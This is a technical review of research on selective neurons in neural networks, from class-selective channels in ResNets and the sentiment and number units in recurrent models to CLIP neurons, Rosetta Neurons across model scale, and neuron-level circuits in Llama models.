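If networks can do without class-selective units, it is unclear why they learn them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues investigated this in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). They trained ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured the selectivity index of every channel after each epoch. A ResNet-50 has four successive modules, which they number 4 to 7.

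Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch, mostly within the first 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of the epoch. In modules 4 to 6, it then fell quickly over the next three to five epochs and slowly levelled off, at about 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5 and about 0.4 in module 6. In module 7, the last before the output, it stayed at about 0.7.

To test whether the early selectivity mattered, Ranadive and colleagues removed channels at different points in training, either at random or starting with the most selective. They expressed the remaining accuracy as a share of the intact network's accuracy at that epoch, because accuracy is lower early in training. In modules 4 and 6, removing the most selective channels reduced this share more in early epochs than in later ones, while the effect of random removals stayed about the same. The pattern was less clear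 in module 5.

The most selective channels in all three of these modules became less important over time, but throughout training, removing them did less damage than removing random channels. Module 7 was the only module where removing selective channels did more damage than removing random ones, and this was also true throughout training.

### Suppressing selectivity from the beginning

Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to modules 4 to 6 with α = −20, a very strong setting. If they began at epoch 0, before any training, the early rise disappeared and the network remained significantly less accurate. If they began at any epoch from 1 to 5, the network did almost as well as one without the penalty, so only the first epoch seemed to be critical. With α = −1, the starting epoch made little difference.

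From this, Ranadive and colleagues concluded that early selectivity is essential to successful training, and that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are remnants of that phase. One of their experiments suggests that "essential" is too strong. When they applied the penalty from epoch 0 but removed it after the first four epochs, the network recovered fully by about epoch 20. Missing the early rise in selectivity therefore delays learning but does not by itself cause lasting harm, which occurred only when the penalty was applied from the beginning and never removed.

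It is also unclear whether the network needs class selectivity in particular. In a network with random weights, almost any channel that varies from image to image responds slightly more to some classes than to others. A strong penalty may therefore push the channels towards responding equally to every image, which would remove other useful information too. After an epoch of training, the network has useful features, which further training tends to keep because losing them would raise the cross-entropy term. Penalising selectivity for arbitrary groups of images, instead of classes, would help to show whether the harm comes from losing class selectivity or from losing information in general.

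Raising selectivity in the first four epochs, with α = 1, 5, 10 or 20, also made networks do worse than the ordinary network. With either too much or too little selectivity, the networks predicted a few classes too often in the first epochs. Ranadive and colleagues take this as a sign that the network normally learns roughly the right amount of selectivity, but it could also be that any strong interference at this stage disrupts learning.

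### Shortcuts through an almost linear network

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units arise early in training because the network is nearly linear at that stage. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so depth brings no advantage yet. The quickest way to reduce the loss may then be for every layer to learn crude class detectors. For example, a channel in an early layer might respond to blue, which is more common in pictures of ships than of dogs, and the skip connections could pass this signal almost unchanged to the output. As the layers begin to do different things, early layers can provide more general features, and the crude detectors lose their value.

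Their evidence comes from centered kernel alignment, which measures how similar two layers are by checking whether the pairs of images that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. In the first few epochs, module 4 was very similar to the later modules and to the output layer. This similarity then dropped to a low level around when selectivity fell.

This timing fits the hypothesis, but layers can be similar without the network being linear. Skip connections make a ResNet's layers similar even before training, because they copy each block's input to its output. A more direct test would be to measure how well a linear classifier can reproduce the network's predictions at each epoch. In the smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity rose early only in modules 6 and 7, yet applying the penalty from epoch 0 still did more harm than applying it from epoch 5. The early rise in the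 first two modules is therefore not needed to explain that harm.

Correlations between units rise and fall similarly in much simpler networks. Liu and Wang found that, as small, fully connected networks learned to recognise digits, large groups of units became correlated within about 100 updates, when the loss was falling fastest, and then shrank over the rest of training. The effect was weaker in larger networks. Units that detect the same class would be correlated, but so would units that share any other feature, so this is at most indirect support for early class detectors.

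Changing the order in which classes are presented during training can also concentrate class-specific learning without improving accuracy. In *Dynamical Batching*, Ratier-Werbin, Lozano and Ruiz-García (2026) trained small networks on batches that emphasised each class in turn. The differences between the resulting class-specific states were concentrated in 19% of the weights, compared with 32% for the fluctuations of ordinary training. This happened whether or not the method improved accuracy. The study measured weights rather than the selectivity of units, but it is another case in which specialisation results from how a network was trained and not because the network needs it.

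### How neurons specialise in transformers

Experiments with the selectivity penalty have so far used only convolutional networks with at most 1,000 labelled classes. The penalty cannot be applied directly to a language model, because ordinary text has no predefined classes. It also depends on a single index that, among other faults, does not distinguish a unit that responds to a whole class from one that responds to half of it. In recent work on transformers, researchers have instead observed how neurons and features change during normal training.

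A language model can learn some grammar very early in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, as it trained on 286 billion tokens. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, within the first 1.5% of training, its accuracy at choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject rose from about 50%, or chance, to over 90%. Its internal activity also changed sharply in this period. The study used checkpoints from around this shift to train a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder used to find features shared between checkpoints. Those features are combinations of neurons, so the result shows when grammatical knowledge appears but not whether single neurons become selective for it.

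*TopK Language Models* (2025) traced individual neurons in a 24-layer transformer that keeps only the strongest values in a layer's hidden vector and sets the rest to zero. This operation acts on single coordinates, which encourages them to align with features, and it lets researchers follow the same coordinate through layers and checkpoints. During training, coordinate 894 gradually became selective for the token "work" in more layers, without the early peak found in the ResNets. But this is one example from a model designed to have sparse activity, so it provides little evidence about how common either pattern is in ordinary transformers.

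The importance of individual neurons can keep changing long after a model has begun to specialise. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examined OLMoE and OpenMoE, two models whose layers contain many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers ranked the neurons within each expert by importance at successive checkpoints. Rankings at neighbouring checkpoints were similar, with median correlations of 0.94 for OLMoE and 0.84 for OpenMoE, but the correlations between the first and last checkpoints were only 0.34 and 0.45.

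The router might have caused these changes by sending different tokens to each expert. To check this, the researchers selected intervals in which at most 5% of the router's traffic had moved but the neuron rankings had changed noticeably. On new text, 209 of 240 such intervals in OLMoE and 22 of 27 in OpenMoE met both conditions again, so the rankings changed even where routing was largely stable.

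Specialisation by domain was much steadier. After 20 billion tokens, the sets of neurons important for text from one domain already overlapped far more with each other than with the sets for other domains, and this held for the rest of training. A model can keep a stable division between domains while the importance of its individual neurons changes. A neuron that looks important at one checkpoint may matter much less at a later one, so researchers who study single neurons need to check them again after further training.

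## Selective neurons in large models and how they change with size

Some neurons in models trained on raw text or captioned images respond selectively to things people can name, even though these models are given no labelled classes. Three well-known cases, from 2017, 2019 and 2021, differ in how closely they resemble the concept cells of the human brain.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favorable. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's final state after each review in labelled test collections, and found one unit that strongly predicted whether a review was favorable. A threshold on this unit alone classified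 92.30% of film reviews from the website IMDB correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. The network generated favorable reviews when the unit's value was held at 1 and unfavorable ones when it was held at −1, though some of the unfavorable reviews contained favorable sentences.

Radford and colleagues took the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% as a sign that the unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* that the other units together hold nearly as much. When they refitted the classifier without that unit, accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, it rose from 91.76% to 91.87%. Classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen units usually did better on these sentences than the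 sentiment neuron alone, which reached 88.52%.

This ablation changed only the classifier and left the unit in place in the language model, so it shows that the classifier can work without the unit but not whether the language model can. Holding the unit's value fixed shows that it influences the text, but testing whether the model depends on the unit would require removing it from the running network.

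The sentiment neuron has little in common with a concept cell. It signals both favorable and unfavorable text, whereas a concept cell is nearly silent until its subject appears. It also follows the tone of the current passage, so its value can change within a review. The network's whole final state is similarly sensitive to recent words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank test sentence, the full classifier's accuracy fell to 52%.

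### Units for singular and plural

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, removed individual units from a language model trained on Wikipedia. The model had two layers of 650 units. They tested whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets", where the verb must agree with "boy" rather than the nearer noun, "cars". They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn. Two units in the second layer, 988 and 776, had unusually large effects. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than 10%.

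| Beginning of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | little change | 78.3% |

The network needs unit 988 for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones, but only when other words separate the subject from the verb. To carry the information across those words, the units use the memory cell that each unit in an LSTM network has. At every word, the cell's content changes as follows:

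new content = f × old content + i × candidate

Both f and i lie between 0 and 1. A unit can store the subject's number by raising i at the subject, then keep it by holding f near 1 and i near 0 until the verb. Lakretz and colleagues found a third unit, 1150, that is active from the subject to the verb. Its unusually strong connections to both number units push their f up and their i down. When unit 1150's activity drops after the verb, the number units can store a new subject.

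Ten other units encode whether the most recent noun is singular or plural. That is enough to match the verb to its subject in simple sentences, but in "the boy near the cars" these units encode the plural "cars" instead of the singular subject "boy". Removing them reduced accuracy on the simple sentences significantly more than removing ten random units.

Lakretz and colleagues call units 988 and 776 "grandmother cells". Like a concept cell, each responds similarly to inputs that differ in many ways, such as "boy" and "car" when they are singular subjects. But it stores a grammatical property rather than recognising a person or thing. The causal evidence is much stronger than for the sentiment neuron, because no other unit consistently reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences to about chance when removed. The key findings also held in networks trained from different starting weights.

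### Neurons for people in CLIP

CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, has an image network and a text network that learn to give matching outputs for a picture and its caption. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image network in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One neuron in a late layer responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings of him, and pictures of the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it to the Halle Berry neuron recorded in a human patient.

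Such neurons did not seem rare. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable and another 18% to be polysemantic with interpretable parts. But they judged neurons mainly by the images and words that activated them most, which can make a neuron look more selective than it is.

They labelled about 650 images to examine one neuron, which responds to Donald Trump, across its whole range of activity. Over 90% of the images that drove it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. At lower levels, it also responded to associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags pushed its activity below zero.

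Of the three cases, these neurons are the most like concept cells. Goh and colleagues caution against the term "concept neurons" and compare them to topics instead, because they also respond to related things. But human concept cells do this too; one responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda.

CLIP also recognises many things without a dedicated neuron. It represents most people through combinations of neurons. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that the researchers never found a neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken there.

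The causal evidence for CLIP's neurons is indirect. One neuron responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", and writing those characters on a picture of a dog can make the model classify it as a piggy bank. However, the added text changes the activity of many neurons, so the error does not show what this neuron does on its own.

### Counting the neurons that models share

These cases became known because they were striking, so they are little help in judging how common selective neurons are or whether larger models have more of them. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted a whole population instead. They studied Rosetta Neurons, whose activity closely follows that of a neuron in an independently trained model.

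To find them, they run the same inputs through two models and record every MLP neuron. Language models split text into tokens differently, so the comparison uses stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. For images, it uses a common grid of positions. The similarity of neuron u in one model and neuron v in the other is the correlation of their activity:

similarity = average over positions of [(u − mean of u) / SD of u] × [(v − mean of v) / SD of v]

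Two neurons match only if each is the other's most similar neuron in the opposite model. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons could in principle match by chance.

Dravid and colleagues found very few matches in networks with random, untrained weights, and the number did not grow systematically with size. When they shuffled the positions in one trained model, so that they compared activity on different inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The trend therefore depends on similar responses to the same inputs.

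The team compared language models of similar size across four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) on about 10 million tokens. These models had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. They also compared image-recognition models of 80 million to 5 billion parameters with image-generating models, using 50,000 generated pictures. To see whether generated pictures distorted the matching, they tested two recognition models and found about 93% as many matches with generated pictures as with real photographs.

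In both domains, the number of Rosetta Neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, that 50-fold increase yields about ten times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of its starting value.

The fits are very close, but each curve has only three to six points, and a power law can easily fit three points well. The exponents were also similar across model families and under a looser matching rule, which is more persuasive. One vision family, DINOv3, showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suggest this may be because its training includes constraints on the network's intermediate activity that its predecessor, DINOv2, was trained without.

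### How selective the shared neurons are

For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured a neuron's selectivity by its effect on the output. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's running representation of the text. They compared this vector's direction with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary to see which tokens the neuron makes more likely. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is 0 for a bell curve and large when a few values lie far from the rest. For example, if 50 of 50,000 tokens have similarities ten standard deviations above the mean of the others, which follow a bell curve, the excess kurtosis is about 7.7.

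The average rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, and stayed near zero for the other neurons. But this measure does not depend on what makes a neuron respond. A neuron that responds only to French might score low because it slightly raises the probability of thousands of French words, while one that responds to many unrelated passages might score high because it promotes a single word.

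For vision models, Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where the neuron was active, and had it judge whether one coherent visual feature explained them all. As model size increased, the share of neurons that passed this test rose among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the others. The researchers call this growing gap the Neuron Polarization Effect.

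They also tested whether GPT-5.4 could use the 20 images to predict a neuron's response to new ones. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was fairly easy, since five of the new images produced the strongest responses after the original 20 and the other five came from the bottom half of responses. Like Zhou's precision method, the judgement doesn't take account of moderate responses.

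### Why the number grows more slowly than the network

Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which features compete for limited capacity, as in earlier toy models of superposition. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance w of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score s. In the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly, s is the variance in activity due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else, including a fixed amount of noise. They assume that a network with N neurons distributes isolation so as to maximise

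Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a mixed neuron cleaner helps more than further purifying a clean one. The limit reflects the assumption that the total variance of the neurons' activity grows in proportion to N.

At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must bring the same gain for every feature that has any, so wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ) is equal for all of them. This gives

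sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to a cut-off rank r₀. Features beyond the cut-off have no isolation and exist only in mixtures. Adding up the scores shows that the total is roughly proportional to r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). If a feature produces a Rosetta Neuron whenever its score reaches some fixed threshold, the number of Rosetta Neurons also grows as N^(1/β).

The table shows an example with β = 2, κ = 1 and a threshold of 3.

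| Neurons | Cut-off rank | Features above the threshold | Share of neurons | Isolation of the 10th feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101 | about 50 | 0.5% | 101 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | about 500 | 0.05% | 10,019 |

A hundredfold increase in neurons gives ten times as many cleanly represented features, and the features that were already clean become cleaner. Mixed neurons match poorly across models because each network mixes the less important features differently.

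The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The model explains why the number might grow as a power of N with an exponent below 1, but it does not predict the exponent, because nobody has independently measured the importance of the features. Dravid and colleagues also simulated neurons with isolation scores set by the formula. The matching procedure recovered the expected exponents, which supports its use as a detector of isolated features. However, the simulations do not show that training distributes isolation in this way, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not derived the result from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights.

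The model also implies that some neurons become far more variable as networks grow. Because the noise is fixed, a score of 10,019 requires a neuron whose variance is at least 10,019 times that of the noise. The assumptions allow this because they limit only the average variance per neuron. If they limited each neuron's variance, isolation could not keep rising. Researchers could test this prediction by measuring the variance of individual Rosetta Neurons in models of different sizes.

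### A neuron that picks out JavaScript

If the model is right, rarer features should get their own neurons only in larger networks. To test this, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activated each Rosetta Neuron in Pythia most strongly. In larger Pythia models, more of these passages were computer code or mathematics and fewer were general prose or conversation. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mix of data, and random samples of other neurons showed no such shift.

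They then tested whether one specialised neuron could find all the JavaScript in a collection of functions in six programming languages. The JavaScript portion, about 6% of the collection, contained 58,025 functions and 16 million tokens. The researchers chose a Rosetta Neuron from Pythia-6.9B that had seemed selective for JavaScript in different text. They scored each function by the neuron's average activity and kept the highest-scoring functions until they had 16 million tokens. For comparison, they did the same with an unmatched neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript.

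They measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall. They also continued training GPT2-1.5B, an older language model trained on little code, on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Selection | F1 | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta Neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
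| All the JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Because each selection was about as large as the set of JavaScript functions, an F1 of 0.98 means the selection included about 98% of those functions, and about 98% of the functions selected were JavaScript. This is far better than the butterfly unit in AlexNet, where about 98% of the images above its best threshold showed something else. But the butterfly unit's task was harder, because monarchs were much rarer in their collection than JavaScript was here. The JavaScript neuron's activity was also averaged over whole functions, which smooths out brief responses to the wrong thing.

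The unmatched neuron did little better than chance because it also responds to other web code, especially PHP. But the experiment compares only two neurons in one domain, so it cannot show how much better Rosetta Neurons are in general. Dravid and colleagues did not compare the Rosetta Neuron with a simple search for typical JavaScript keywords, which might work almost as well. They also used the neuron only as a detector and did not test whether Pythia needs it to write JavaScript.

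### Whether the matching creates the pattern

Matching neurons across models may favor those that are already selective, since neurons that respond to a mix of features seldom have a close counterpart in another model. So it is unsurprising that Rosetta Neurons are more selective than the rest. The gap also grows with model size, which is more interesting, but this too could partly result from the matching.

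Suppose the selectivity of neurons follows the same bell curve in small and large models, and the matching picks the most selective 10% in the small model and the most selective 2% in the large one. The average of the selected neurons then rises from 1.8 to 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, even though the curve is the same. Selection cannot explain the whole effect, because it would also slightly raise the average of the remaining neurons, from 0.20 to 0.05 standard deviations below the mean, whereas in the vision models those neurons became less selective according to GPT-5.4. Plotting the selectivity of all neurons at each size, without dividing them into two groups, would show how much of the effect is due to selection.

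A neuron can also recur across models without being selective for a topic. In Dalvi and colleagues' translation models, for example, some shared neurons track word position. Those models performed worse without their most strongly shared neurons. Dravid and colleagues did not report removing any neurons, so it is unclear whether large models depend on their Rosetta Neurons.

### Intervening on neurons for abstract concepts

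Other recent studies have changed the activity of concept-selective neurons in language models and tested the effects. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, looked for neurons selective for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They gave Llama-3-8B and other models 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked which trait each statement measured. For each trait, they ranked neurons by average precision, which is high when the statements about that trait produce the neuron's strongest responses. The most selective neurons for different traits overlapped much less than chance would predict.

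They then raised the activity of the neurons for one trait to a very high value and lowered the activity of the neurons for another. A simple classifier that takes one layer's activity as input switched to the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. The model's own answers switched as intended at most about half of the time, and the model often named a third trait instead.

This is causal evidence about large groups of neurons. Each intervention changed the top 30% of neurons in a layer or in the whole model, and changing a single layer had almost no effect on the answers. Harada and Hamada chose and tested the neurons on the same 60 statements, and they report no comparison with random groups of the same size. The task was to recognise what a statement measures, so the results do not show that these neurons give the model a personality.

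*TopK Language Models* provides causal evidence that a single neuron can influence what a model writes, though in a model designed to have sparse activity. When the researchers added a constant to the activation of one neuron selective for "work", the model wrote much more about work after the prompt "Once upon a time." This doesn't show that the model needs that neuron to write about work.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides the best evidence that a single neuron can be both necessary and sufficient for a model to recall facts about an entity. The study searched for these "entity cells" in seven language models by ranking MLP neurons by how consistently they responded to different prompts about the same entity. In all seven, the candidates were mostly in early layers. The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, where suppressing an entity's neuron stopped the model from recalling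 facts about that entity but not about others. For most entities, activating one neuron was enough for the model to give correct facts, even when the prompt did not mention the entity.

Like concept cells, these neurons respond selectively to an entity across different contexts, although the tests used only text. The experiments do not show that the neuron's own connections store the facts, because the neuron might instead give access to facts stored in later layers. The causal effects also varied between model families, so the results from Qwen2.5-7B may not apply to language models in general.

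## Whether small sets of neurons explain what a language model does

Neurons that represent a single entity, like those in Qwen2.5-7B, are a special case. Choosing a verb form or adding two numbers involves many neurons, and researchers disagree about whether single neurons are the right parts to study. From about 2022, the usual view was that they are not, because most neurons in language models seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Work on toy models of superposition offered a reason for this, and researchers trained additional networks to separate the features that the neurons appeared to mix. Since 2025, several studies have returned to neurons and found that, for some purposes, they work about as well as the separated features.

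### Learned features as a replacement for neurons

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activity x from one place in a model, such as the output of an MLP, and re-expresses it through a longer list of features f:

f = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping few features active, either by penalising activity or by keeping only the k largest values. Each active feature adds a fixed direction, a column of W_dec, to the reconstruction. In the earlier example, two units store three features in directions 120 degrees apart. An autoencoder with three features could use those directions as both encoder and decoder weights. The activity (−0.5, 0.87) then gives the values −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The nonlinearity keeps only the second, and the decoder turns it back into (−0.5, 0.87).

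A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Researchers can therefore use it in place of the MLP to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. The result is a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that produces some behavior.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders only approximate an MLP's output. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested published examples of both on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The autoencoder accounted for 70% of the variance in the MLP's output and the transcoder for 64%. Ye and colleagues also point out that an MLP already has the form of a transcoder. Each neuron's input weights determine when it is active, and its output weights form the direction it adds. The layer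 tested has 9,216 neurons, and the transcoder has 16,384 features. Since the MLP reproduces its own output perfectly, a learned dictionary is worth having only if its features are easier to understand or fewer of them are needed.

### Selective, sufficient and single-meaning neurons

People who argue for studying neurons often conflate three claims, none of which implies the others: that some neurons are selective, that a few neurons suffice for a given task, and that each neuron has one meaning.

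Suppose three neurons each make "are" more likely than "is". All three respond to plural subjects, but one also responds to recipes, another to dates and the third to computer code. After "The parents", the three together are enough to determine the verb, although none has a single meaning. A fourth neuron might be perfectly selective, responding only to plural subjects, but be of no use for the task because its output weights are close to zero.

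### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that a few neurons can be enough to explain what a language model does. The team studied Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. The model had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". In some sentences, another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, the team used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

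The measure m is how far the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one, as the difference between their output scores before the softmax. To test a circuit, the researchers fix every candidate part outside it at its average value and compute

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that all the candidate parts are at their averages. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit fixed at its averages and everything else left alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it should be able to do the task.

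For example, suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with all neurons removed, and 4.8 with only the circuit. Faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. If m is 1.2 without the circuit, completeness is 0.05. Both numbers are needed because when two groups of neurons do the same job, either one alone may be faithful, but removing one leaves the other working, so completeness stays high.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than learned features. Arora and colleagues found that these studies had used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons themselves. The neurons come before the down-projection, the matrix that turns their activity into that output. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. One active neuron adds a vector to the output that slightly changes thousands of coordinates, and a circuit has to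 include a large share of them to preserve that neuron's effect. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately and gives the layer a privileged basis.

The other improvement was a better way of choosing neurons. Testing every neuron by removing it would take far too long, so researchers estimate each one's effect from gradients, which measure how much the output changes with a small change in the neuron. The score of a neuron is

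(activity in this sentence − activity in its counterpart) × gradient of m

An ordinary gradient can mislead in a deep network, because small and large changes may have very different effects. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activity values. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers when calculating the gradient. For example, if a nonlinearity has reduced a value of 3 to 2.7, RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.9. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten, and it picked better neurons. About 200 of them gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching circuits built from autoencoder features.

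The 200 neurons are not enough to do the task by themselves, because the attention blocks kept running. The other neurons stayed at their average values, so the circuit only had to supply what varied between sentences, mainly whether the subject was singular or plural. The researchers also counted a neuron separately at each token. The connections were far less sparse than the neurons. To reach a faithfulness above 80% starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

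### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then looked for intermediate steps of reasoning. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised the answer to the whole question. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found features for the intermediate step in one of their models, using transcoders whose features can write to several layers.

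In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the search returned 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the five likeliest next tokens. Machine-written descriptions were available for all the model's neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test each group, they multiplied its activity by factors between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top answer. For every group except the one for states, this changed the answer in ways that fit the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

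One neuron, described as active on the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had a large effect on its own. In most of the 50 questions of this type, multiplying its activity by some factor from 0 to 2 changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas.

The steering results are good evidence that the model handles the state as a separate step, but they do not show that each neuron has a single meaning. According to their descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, while one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". Each neuron matches its label only loosely, and together they narrow down the answer. The choice of groups also followed the earlier Anthropic study, and the explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons in the circuit.

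### Groups found without choosing a task

Starting from a chosen task may reveal a neat circuit but little about the rest of the model. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started from the neurons instead. They ran the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages and used gradients to find the five neurons in each layer that most affected the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into closely linked groups, which they call communities.

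They then tested the communities on ten million new passages. The measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's normal prediction p and its altered prediction q,

D = Σ p log(p/q)

summed over all possible next tokens. It is 0 when the predictions are identical. A community passed for a given passage if it met three conditions in some set of layers. Setting its neurons to zero had to change the prediction (D of at least 0.7), and setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero had to leave it nearly intact (D of at most 0.2). Finally, setting both to zero had to change the prediction, because any community would seem sufficient in layers that don't matter. A few neurons that are important for almost every passage stayed on throughout.

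One community of six neurons, spread across six layers with 86,016 neurons in total, makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Without these six neurons, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Removing them gave a median divergence of 4.99 on 8,000 passages ending in "an". Keeping them and four of the always-active neurons, while setting all other neurons in the six layers to zero, gave 0.053. This test is stricter than the one for subject-verb agreement, which set the other neurons to their averages, but the remaining 26 layers still worked normally.

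The community is also selective as a group. Of the 20,339 passages on which it passed all the tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an".

However, none of the six neurons is individually necessary. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 on/off combinations on 100 passages. With only the six neurons and the always-active ones on, the mean divergence was 0.06, and removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07. The strongest neuron was nearly enough without the other five (0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were off), but the other five could fully replace it. The five "dog" units described earlier are redundant in the same way. Other communities are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

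Thousands of communities of neurons passed the test on some passages. Their functions include closing brackets, choosing between "is" and "are" after "there", and multiplication. Without the multiplication community, the model continued "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of the correct answer, 47.

But together the communities covered only 10.3% of the new passages, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A passage counted as covered if a community accounted for the contribution of just one layer. When the researchers required at least 12 layers, coverage fell to 3.3%. Most of the coverage came from common phrases, the suppression of particular words, formatting and grammar. Of the covered passages that the team classified, 2.9% involved retrieval and computation. The method examines only the last token of each passage and can miss groups for rare tasks, so the true share may be higher.

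### How many neurons each token needs

Researchers can also measure how many neurons a model needs for each token, rather than look for groups that recur. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. They tested sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that the experts chosen for each token contain 4,096 neurons. Keeping the 320 most active ones for each token and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The test left unchanged one expert that processes every token.

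Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from this one model, so inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many for each token. Whether larger models are "sparser" therefore depends on whether we care about the share, which measures how selectively a model uses its neurons, or the number, which a person has to deal with to follow the computation.

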